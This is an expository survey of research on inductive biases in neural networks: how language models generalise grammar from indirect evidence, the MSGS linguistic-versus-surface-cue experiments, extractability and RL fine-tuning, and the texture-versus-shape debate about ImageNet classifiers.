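Other researchers have removed one construction at a time from natural text to test whether a network can learn it from the rest. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, started with three million sentences from Wikipedia and wrote 15 filters. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a noun with a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". The remaining text still included such phrases in objects, and verbs agreeing with other kinds of subject, so it contained the evidence needed to choose "doesn't appear" over "don't appear" after "a sketch of lights".

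The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of about the same size on each filtered text and on the full text, with five seeds each, for a total of 160 networks. On the constructions removed by a filter, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points for the LSTMs and 4.6 for the transformers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transformers were clearly better at predicting words, but this did not lead to better generalisation. Some drops were much larger than these averages. When prepositional phrases in subjects were removed, the LSTMs' accuracy on the matching test fell from 81.3% to 58.1%, while the transformers' fell by only 7.9 points.

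This differs from an ambiguous-cue experiment because the filter removes one kind of conflict case but leaves others, such as sentences with a relative clause inside the subject. A network that uses those has learned the rule from data that support it. The result therefore shows whether indirect evidence can replace direct evidence, but shows less about what the network would do if no sentence favoured either rule. The text was also adult prose and several times larger than Yedetore and colleagues' training set.

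Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find the sentences responsible. They trained five transformers on the same Wikipedia text and estimated how much each training sentence contributed to the models' grammatical choices, using a method called *influence functions*:

change in error without sentence i ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences, gᵢ measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss on sentence i, and q does the same for the model's error on the grammatical test pairs. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. The score is large when learning from sentence i moves the weights in a direction that also improves the model's choices on the test pairs. The researchers then scaled the scores so that sentences with an unusually strong effect on the weights would not dominate.

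For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained the models. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing one phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on other phenomena by only 0.3, so the sentences helped mainly with the phenomenon they were chosen for.

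Many of the influential sentences contained part of the relevant structure. For a test sentence in which "themselves" refers to a subject with a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which links the pronoun to its subject in a similar way but has no relative clause. However, accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had barely learned, where the change may reflect shifting word preferences. Dai and colleagues leave open whether speech to children contains similar evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) tested indirect evidence with invented words and found only weak generalisation, so networks do not always make good use of such evidence.

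### Piantadosi, Warstadt and Bowman, and Lan and colleagues

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He holds that their architecture is relatively unconstrained, and that their success shows a learner can acquire grammar from modest amounts of data without strong built-in limits. Large models do refute the claim that no system could learn English syntax from text without a built-in grammar. When models train on about as much language as a child hears, the island results give his case some support, but question formation, the example Chomsky relied on most, gives it much less. His description of the architecture as relatively unconstrained is also doubtful, since recurrent networks and transformers prefer different rules on some tasks.

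Warstadt and Bowman are more cautious. They treat a network that learns some piece of grammar under human-like conditions as proof that the piece is learnable under those conditions. They ask researchers to remove the networks' advantages, especially the excess of text, and to interpret failures carefully, because networks lack the sights and social contact that children have. PoSH-Bench follows the first recommendation by matching its text to a child's input in amount and type, but it does not reproduce a child's other experience. Its results are consistent with Warstadt and Bowman's caution about both successes and failures.

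In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (draft 2023, published in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2026), Lan, Chemla and Katzir use networks to defend the argument. They propose language models as a way to judge what a child's input justifies, which has always been hard to do. Other researchers had reported that the models learn many island constraints. Lan and colleagues tested the exceptions, such as "Which paper did you file without reading?", in which a question word relates to a gap inside an island because there is another gap outside it. The models did not handle these exceptions as speakers do. If models trained on far more language than any child encounters still miss a pattern that people know, a learner without the right bias probably would not learn it from the text.

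That inference is stronger than one from a small network trained on a small text, because the models' excess of data makes the conclusion harder to reach. But it assumes that a language model is a good stand-in for general-purpose learners. *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post on a language-acquisition reading group's blog, shares the paper's aim but questions this assumption, particularly when nobody has checked whether the model learns in a way that people might. A model could miss the exceptions because of its objective or architecture, even if another learner with no knowledge of grammar would find them.

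Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs)*, argues that networks' successes do not undermine innate grammar because networks and children differ so much in their environments and learning resources. Dai and colleagues' models, for example, performed best after 14 to 17 passes through the same text, whereas children don't hear a year's conversation repeated. But this mismatch also makes networks' failures weaker evidence for innate grammar, and the full title of Bowers's paper claims that the failures support it too.

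Lan and colleagues' evidence may also change as models improve. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a much newer model than the ones in the 2023 draft, scored above 93% on all three of their island subtypes, but they did not test the exceptions. If a newer model did handle the exceptions, the evidence for the argument would be weaker, but this would not refute the argument, because that model would also have been trained on far more language than any child encounters.

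## Does pretraining teach language models which cues to prefer?

Pretraining can change which cue a language model follows when a later task leaves the choice open. PoSH-Bench tests what a model has learned about grammar from its training text by having it compare two sentences. The experiments below instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a new, ambiguous task. Its answers on the conflict set then show which cues it uses among those it can detect.

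The first tests of this kind again used rules of English grammar. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman tested BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, on the question rule and other structural rules. According to Warstadt and colleagues, BERT had probably acquired a structural bias from pretraining. In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), Aaron Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned models that turn one text into another. According to Mueller and Linzen, several pretrained ones, including T5 and BART, followed the hierarchical rule, unlike the networks that McCoy and colleagues and Petty and Frank had trained from random weights. Neither result shows how much pretraining it takes to produce this preference, or whether it extends beyond rules of this type.

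### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages") to answer those questions. Each task is to label sentences 1 or 0. Five of the cues are *surface cues*, which depend only on a sentence's words and letters: whether it begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", is longer than a certain number of words, or is in title case (Like This). Four are *linguistic cues*, which depend on grammar: whether the sentence has an adjective, has an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", has a main verb ending in "-ing", or uses the *control construction*. "Sue is eager to sleep" uses control because Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same, but "likely" describes the event of Sue sleeping, not Sue.

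Pairing each linguistic cue with each surface cue gives 20 ambiguous tasks. A program generates the sentences in groups of eight, covering every combination of the linguistic cue, the surface cue and two sets of templates. In this group, the linguistic cue is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the surface cue is the word "the":

| Use | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
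| Ambiguous training | 1 | 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Ambiguous training | 0 | 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
| Inoculation | 1 | 0 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
| Inoculation | 0 | 1 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
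| Conflict set | 1 | 0 | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Conflict set | 0 | 1 | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |
| Check on new templates | 1 | 1 | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. |
| Check on new templates | 0 | 0 | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. |

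Every sentence contains one verb in "-ing", so a model can't use the linguistic cue just by looking for that ending. The new templates also expose a shortcut, the rule "the first verb ends in -ing". In the first four sentences, this rule works as well as the rule about the main verb. In the last four it always gives the wrong answer, because a verb inside the subject comes first. On the two conflict sentences, a model using the shortcut would give the same answers as one that relied on "the", and only the last two sentences would distinguish them. Each task uses several templates, which makes such shortcuts less likely to fit all the training data. For cues that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the conflict set also uses different words from the training set.

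The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's answers on the conflict set and the labels given by the linguistic cue. Let a and b be the numbers of sentences with linguistic label 1 that the model labels 1 and 0, and let c and d be the corresponding numbers for sentences with linguistic label 0. Then

LBS = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A model that always follows the linguistic cue scores 1, and one that always follows the surface cue scores −1. If there are 100 conflict sentences with each label and the model follows the linguistic cue on 75 of each, the score is (75 × 75 − 25 × 25) / 10,000 = 0.5. A score of zero, like a 50% share in the two-bit table, can have several causes. For example, a model that requires both cues before answering 1 answers 0 to every conflict sentence, so the formula gives 0/0, which researchers count as zero by convention.

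### Detecting a cue and relying on it

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They pretrained 12 of them on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public model, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on nine single-cue tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks with four amounts of inoculation data. They did this at three learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment), for 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

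Most models, including many with little pretraining, scored nearly perfectly on the single-cue controls, so they could detect the linguistic cues. But after fully ambiguous training, all 12 of the researchers' own models mostly followed the surface cues. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred linguistic cues, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn to represent linguistic features from little text but need far more to learn that those features matter.

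Inoculation data, which are sentences like the third and fourth in the table labelled by the linguistic cue, revealed differences among models that all preferred surface cues. Each training set of 10,000 sentences included 10, 30 or 100 of them (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%). The models pretrained on 1 billion words mostly switched to the linguistic cue between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never completed the switch. When the linguistic cue was an irregular verb and the surface cue was title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 inoculating sentences to follow the verb, whereas the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100 to follow it reliably.

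The steady fall in the amount of inoculation needed is good evidence that more pretraining strengthens the preference. The evidence for where the preference changes direction is weaker, because it depends on one public model, which another team had pretrained on news and web text as well as books and Wikipedia, and no model was pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues pointed out that the first pretrained models to do well on practical language tasks were trained on amounts of text in that range. They suggested that earlier models might have failed because they were trained on too little text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

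Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, ran all 20 ambiguous tasks on BERT, which was pretrained on a little over 3 billion words. Its average score was −0.10 over 20 runs of each task. Their own model of about the same size, pretrained on 400 million words of Wikipedia, averaged −0.47. The two results are consistent with a preference that shifts gradually towards linguistic cues as the amount of pretraining text grows.

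### Length and title case

The average of −0.10 conceals very different results for different cues. This table gives the linguistic bias scores that Samuel and colleagues measured for each surface cue, averaged over the four linguistic cues that it competed with:

| Surface cue | BERT | Model pretrained on 400 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than a set number of words | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Contains "the" | 0.28 | −0.63 |
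| "The" comes before "a" | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Begins with "the" | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| Title case | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.47 |

On average, both models followed the linguistic cue far more often than length, but almost always followed title case over the linguistic cue. Warstadt and colleagues had found the same extremes with RoBERTa. Even without inoculation, most of their models followed the linguistic cue over length. Their models generally had a strong preference for title case over the linguistic cues, and a weaker one for "the" and word order. The exception was RoBERTa-base, which usually followed the linguistic cue over "the", even without inoculation.

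Pretraining therefore seems to affect mainly the cues in the middle. The two models differ most on the word "the", where they follow opposite cues. A summary such as "BERT prefers surface cues" is misleading, because replacing the title-case tasks with more length tasks would make BERT's average positive. Warstadt and colleagues also warn that nine cues are too few to support strong conclusions about which linguistic features a model favours.

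### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a 2023 competition to pretrain models on no more text than a child might encounter. Entrants could use either about 10 million or about 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech and simple writing. A looser category allowed other kinds of data. MSGS made up 20% of the final score, and the organisers announced it only two weeks before the deadline so that entrants couldn't design their models around it. They first tried testing the models without fine-tuning, but their baselines often performed at chance, so they fine-tuned each model as Warstadt and colleagues had.

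The table gives some of the results. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. RoBERTa-base and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 are included only for comparison.

| Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP accuracy | MSGS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.29 |
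| Llama 2 | about 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.10 |

All these MSGS scores are positive, but the averages probably include tasks that don't test preference, so a positive score may not mean that a model preferred linguistic cues. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, says the challenge used 11 MSGS tasks, of which six were ambiguous and five were single-cue controls. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023), by another team, reports that control scores were above 0.9 with one exception, and that scores on the ambiguous tasks were lower. A model that scores 0.9 on the five controls and zero on the six ambiguous tasks would average 5 × 0.9 / 11, or about 0.41. Of the models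 in the table, only Contextualizer and the larger ELC-BERT scored higher. With the same control scores, RoBERTa-base's 0.24 would correspond to an average of about −0.3 on the ambiguous tasks.

Even so, two models trained on 100 million words scored much higher than models trained on hundreds or thousands of times as much text. The ELC-BERT team trained for more than 450 passes, and the organisers estimate that the model processed about as many examples as BERT did, from a text only 3% as large. Contextualizer's developers recombined passages from different contexts to get as many training examples as a text of 4 billion words would supply, which worked better than 40 passes through the same examples. Models may therefore not need a large amount of different text, as long as they get enough training on the text they have. However, ELC-BERT also has a different architecture, in which each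 layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so the competition can't show how much of its score comes from repetition.

### Deeper models and simpler text

Mueller and Linzen varied the model's shape and the kind of pretraining text separately. They used variants of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer pretrained to restore missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned these on McCoy and colleagues' question task and on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones. In the passive task's training examples, the object is always the second noun, as in "The raven observed the newts". In its conflict set, the object is the third noun, as in "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock". For that sentence, the subject of the passive is "the peacock" under the hierarchical rule and "the ravens" under the linear rule.

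To compare model shapes, Mueller and Linzen used public models that had each been trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to generalise better, but not consistently. Adding layers helped most. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the number of parameters, with both on the same scale, had a slope of 0.70 for models that differed in number of layers and 0.25 or less for models that differed in layer width. A shallow, wide model did no better on questions than a deeper one with fewer parameters, and did significantly worse on passives. Mueller and Linzen suggested that later layers can combine phrases that earlier layers have built, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

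They then pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children from CHILDES, or on 10 million words of Wikipedia, which contained a similar number of sentences. With eight layers in each half of the model, the network trained on speech to children began 73% of the conflict questions with the main auxiliary, and the network trained on Wikipedia did so for 46%. With only two layers in each half, these rates fell to 49% and 8%. In a wider comparison, 5 million words of speech to children were enough for the model to choose the main auxiliary well over half the time. Models trained on simplified Wikipedia articles or web text needed 100 million words to reach that level, and models trained on ordinary Wikipedia needed 1 billion.

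Mueller and Linzen propose that a small vocabulary and short sentences make grammar easier to learn. The advantage of simplified over ordinary Wikipedia supports this, since the two cover similar subjects. Speech to children has another advantage on this task, because about 30% of it is questions, by the estimate Pullum and Scholz used. Models pretrained on it had therefore seen many more of the kind of sentence they later had to produce. Mueller and Linzen also pretrained both the CHILDES and Wikipedia models for the number of steps at which the CHILDES model did best on these two tasks, which favours the CHILDES model.

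Other results make the effect of pretraining text harder to predict. Adding CHILDES to 100 million words of Wikipedia lowered the score on questions from 27% to 20%, although CHILDES alone gave 73%. Pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia gave 46%, more than the 27% from 100 million. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model once and fine-tuned it with five seeds, so chance differences in pretraining could explain some of these reversals. Yedetore and colleagues found that pretraining on speech to children made their transformers less hierarchical. Their models learned to predict the next word and their fine-tuning examples came from real speech, so their experiment differs from Mueller and Linzen's in several ways that could matter.

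Nearly all the models did well on passives. Pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia gave a score of 98%, compared with 27% on questions. This does not meet the two-task standard for a hierarchical bias. The passive task may also be easier than it looks, because the object comes straight after the verb in both the training and the conflict sentences. A model could get the right answer by choosing the first noun after the verb, without using any structure.

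### How easily a model can extract each cue

Earlier research using probes showed that pretrained language models contain detailed grammatical information, but tests after fine-tuning showed the same models using crude shortcuts. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) explain this apparent contradiction by arguing that two things determine which cue a fine-tuned model uses. The first is the cue's *extractability*, meaning how easily it can be extracted from the model's activations after pretraining. The second is the *evidence* in the fine-tuning data that separates the cue from its rival.

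They measure extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), which depends on both how quickly a probe learns a cue and how accurate it becomes. MDL is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels for a list of sentences they already have. A probe trained on the first few labels predicts the next ones, and a label to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. A label that the probe can only guess (p = 0.5) takes one bit, and one that it predicts with 99% confidence takes about 0.01 bits. If a probe learns the cue from a few examples, nearly all the remaining labels take a small fraction of a bit each, and the total is small. Two cues that probes eventually read with perfect accuracy can therefore have very different MDLs.

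Suppose a task's designer wants the model to use a *target cue*, and a *spurious cue* happens to accompany it. Lovering and colleagues measure the evidence against the spurious cue as the share of training examples that have it without the target. When this share is zero, the data are fully ambiguous, and the account predicts that the model will use whichever cue is easier to extract. If the target is harder to extract, the model will need more evidence before it switches to the target.

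This offers another way to read the MSGS results. Warstadt and colleagues took near-perfect control scores as a sign that a model already represented a linguistic cue, and concluded that further pretraining teaches it which cues to prefer. But a control score measures accuracy at the end of training, and a model can reach nearly 100% on two cues while needing far more examples to learn one of them. Further pretraining might therefore make linguistic cues steadily easier to extract without separately teaching the model which cues matter. The differences between surface cues fit this reading. Title case changes the capital letters throughout the sentence, so a model can detect it almost anywhere, while length requires the model to count. Warstadt and colleagues also note that some surface cues are less obvious than they look because RoBERTa splits words into pieces. Researchers could test the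 two explanations by measuring the MDL of each cue in the 13 RoBERTa models. If extractability is the whole explanation, linguistic cues should become easier to extract than surface cues at about the same amount of pretraining at which the preferences change.

### A test with reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model gets the correct label for every example. Developers also train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same two factors predict the outcome of this kind of training.

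Cruz and colleagues started with GPT-2, which had not been trained with rewards before, and gave it the openings of film reviews to continue. A separate model scored the sentiment of each result. The reward was higher for positive text if the prompt contained the target cue, and higher for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target cue was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious cue was the word "review" after the rating. They calculated *relative extractability* as the minimum description length (MDL) of the spurious cue divided by that of the target, so a value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. They designed six such tasks for film reviews, with values from 0.19 to 5.64, and a few others with a different reward.

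When the training prompts were fully ambiguous, models got higher rewards on the conflict prompts in tasks where the target was relatively easy to extract. With the easiest targets, the model did well on prompts containing only the spurious cue even when training gave it no evidence against that cue. Harder targets took more evidence:

- In one task, the target cue was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious cue was the word "A" at the start. Relative extractability was 0.65, and 1% of training prompts had to show the spurious cue alone before the model did well.
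- With the rating and the word "review", relative extractability was 0.57 and the model needed 5%.
- When the target was an even number of spaces near the start and the spurious cue was an initial hyphen, relative extractability was 0.19 and the model needed 50%.

In a smaller experiment on strings of digits, a transformer trained from random weights gave a similar ordering.

However, the models did not always learn the target cue itself. The evidence consisted only of prompts with the spurious cue alone, never the target alone. As in the two-bit case, such examples leave two possible rules, "follow the target" and "require both cues". The second is wrong for prompts that contain only the target, and results on those prompts were mixed. More evidence clearly helped with the rating task but not with most of the others. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned each type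 of training prompt separately instead of finding the target. When the target was very hard to extract and most training prompts lacked it, the model also seemed to learn to write negative text every time.

The correlation with extractability supports Lovering and colleagues' account, but it depends on few tasks. The researchers deliberately made one of the two cues almost impossible to extract in the tasks at both ends of the range of relative extractability. A model that cannot detect one cue has no choice between the two, so those tasks provide little evidence about preference. Without them, relative extractability for film reviews ranges only from 0.57 to 1.58. The researchers also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither cue. They considered this normal practice because a developer wouldn't use such a model, but it means the results apply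 only to runs in which training worked.

### The age of the models

These experiments all used older models. GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 date from 2018 to 2020, Llama 2 is from 2023, and the models of Samuel and colleagues, from 2024, have fewer than 100 million parameters. The thresholds between 1 billion and 30 billion words are for RoBERTa and may not apply to the much larger models of 2026, which go through several kinds of further training before release. GPT-5.4's high scores on PoSH-Bench don't show whether newer models behave the same way, because that test measures which sentence is more predictable to a model without first training the model on ambiguous examples.

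To repeat MSGS on a recent model, researchers would only need to be able to fine-tune it and read its answers. To test Lovering and colleagues' explanation, they would also need access to its activations, since the MDL of a cue depends on what a probe can learn from them. Outside researchers can get activations from models whose weights are public, but they would need the developer's help for other models.

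## Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

Many image classifiers label an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant", while people almost always label it "cat". Researchers often cite this result as evidence that networks have an inductive bias towards texture. But the classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, which is not an ambiguous training set. Shape and texture mostly go together in these photographs, since things shaped like cats usually have fur, but nothing guarantees that they agree on every image or predict the label equally well. A classifier that follows texture may have learned that texture is the better guide to ImageNet's labels, much as networks trained on the original Colored MNIST learned to follow colour.

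### Making images with conflicting cues

A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors. An earlier result by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge suggested that CNNs do not recognise things by shape. They built CNNs that could use only small patches of an image, and one limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. On the standard account, by contrast, early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into parts and then whole objects, so the network recognises things by shape.

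Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared the two explanations directly. They first removed cues from the images and found that networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may need texture, or they may do badly on any image unlike the photographs they trained on. The researchers therefore wanted test images that contained both cues and looked less like drawings.

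They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, including animals, vehicles and household objects such as bottles and clocks. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these showed skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture image for a bottle showed many bottles together. They kept only images that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that the networks could recognize each cue on its own before it was mixed with another.

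They combined the images by *style transfer*, a method that adjusts the pixels of an image until it resembles one picture in content and another in style. A pretrained network judges both resemblances. For content, its activations must be close to those for the cat photograph, position by position. For style, the image must match the elephant skin on a table of numbers, one for each pair of detectors i and j:

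Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

Here Fᵢ(p) is how strongly detector i responds at position p. The sum records which detectors respond together but not where, so it captures the texture of the elephant's skin but not the layout of its body.

There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category, and the researchers made five images for each, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same category, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. The networks answer with one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers mapped each relevant class to one of the 16 categories ("tabby cat" counts as "cat"). They then calculated the *shape bias*:

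shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right answer, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all of them chose texture more often than shape. Another ten people were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but they still chose shape much of the time.

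To find out whether a CNN could learn to rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. The network limited to 9-pixel patches got 10% of these stylised images right within five guesses, compared with 70% of the originals. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images got 79%, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore follow either cue. The cue-conflict test somewhat favours the retrained network, because both its training images and the test images were made by style transfer, although with different methods.

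### Where the texture bias comes from

A network might follow texture because CNNs find texture easier to learn, whatever the data. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with a single-cue control, training networks on conflict images labelled by either shape or texture. They used the images from Geirhos and colleagues, a set of photographs with different kinds of visual noise, and *Navon figures*, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Navon figures allow the fairest comparison, because the two cues are the same 26 letters at different sizes. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training.

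The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from the inductive biases of CNNs. The result shows that CNNs have no general difficulty with shape, but not which cue they would follow if both predicted the label equally well, because only one cue predicted it in each of these tasks.

They then changed how they cropped the ordinary ImageNet photographs used for training. Developers usually train on *random crops*, which are pieces covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area, enlarged to a standard size. A small crop from a photograph of a cat often shows fur but not the whole cat. When the researchers trained on the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in three other architectures. However, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

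Changing the appearance of the photographs had a larger effect. The researchers distorted colours, blurred images and added noise, each in half of the training examples. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are percentages of all the conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
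|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to 75% of examples | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

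The final network chose shape more often than texture without training on any stylised images. Its shape answers more than tripled, so it had become better at using shape as well as worse at using texture. It also recognised more hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes (30.5%, up from 22.4%), but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower. We would expect this pattern if texture is a useful cue in ImageNet and standard training encourages networks to use it.

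The training objective had smaller effects. Training ResNet-50 to tell whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then training a classifier on its fixed activations, raised its shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. But shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, so nearly all of the apparent move towards shape came from a loss of texture recognition.

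Another objective, SimCLR, trains a network without labels to produce similar activations for different altered versions of the same photograph. The resulting network had a shape bias of 37.0%, but ordinary training with the same alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

Architecture made less difference than the changes to the photographs. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Details of training can produce differences of about this size within one architecture. AlexNet scored 42.9% on the conflict images for Geirhos and colleagues and 28.2% on the same images for Hermann and colleagues.

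The researchers also trained probes on the activations of texture-biased networks. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. A probe on ResNet-50 just before the final pooling step identified shape in 66.2% and texture in 80.9%. Shape was harder to decode from later layers in both networks. Both networks therefore detected shapes that had little influence on their answers.

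### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the apparent texture bias came from the cue-conflict images. When style transfer gives an image the texture of a chair, the image also takes on the chair's colours and pieces of its outline, so a "texture" answer may be a response to colour or to small shapes. Style transfer also covers the background with texture, so the image contains much more texture than shape, and a CNN adds up evidence from every position. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have directed their attention to shape.

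Geirhos and colleagues had already run an experiment relevant to the objection about the background. They cut textures into the outline of an object and left everything around it white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as the objection predicts, but the researchers considered the images harder to interpret because they do not separate shape from texture cleanly. The objection about icons remains open, since the participants told to click on textures used the same icons.

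Burgert and colleagues also reject the method of forcing a choice. A cue can win a conflict because it stands out, even if a network seldom needs it in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
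- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object.
- For texture, they used a *bilateral filter*, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows *relative accuracy*, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

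| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

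The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. The shuffle is strong evidence that texture alone is not enough for the standard network, because each piece was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, yet most of the network's answers were wrong.

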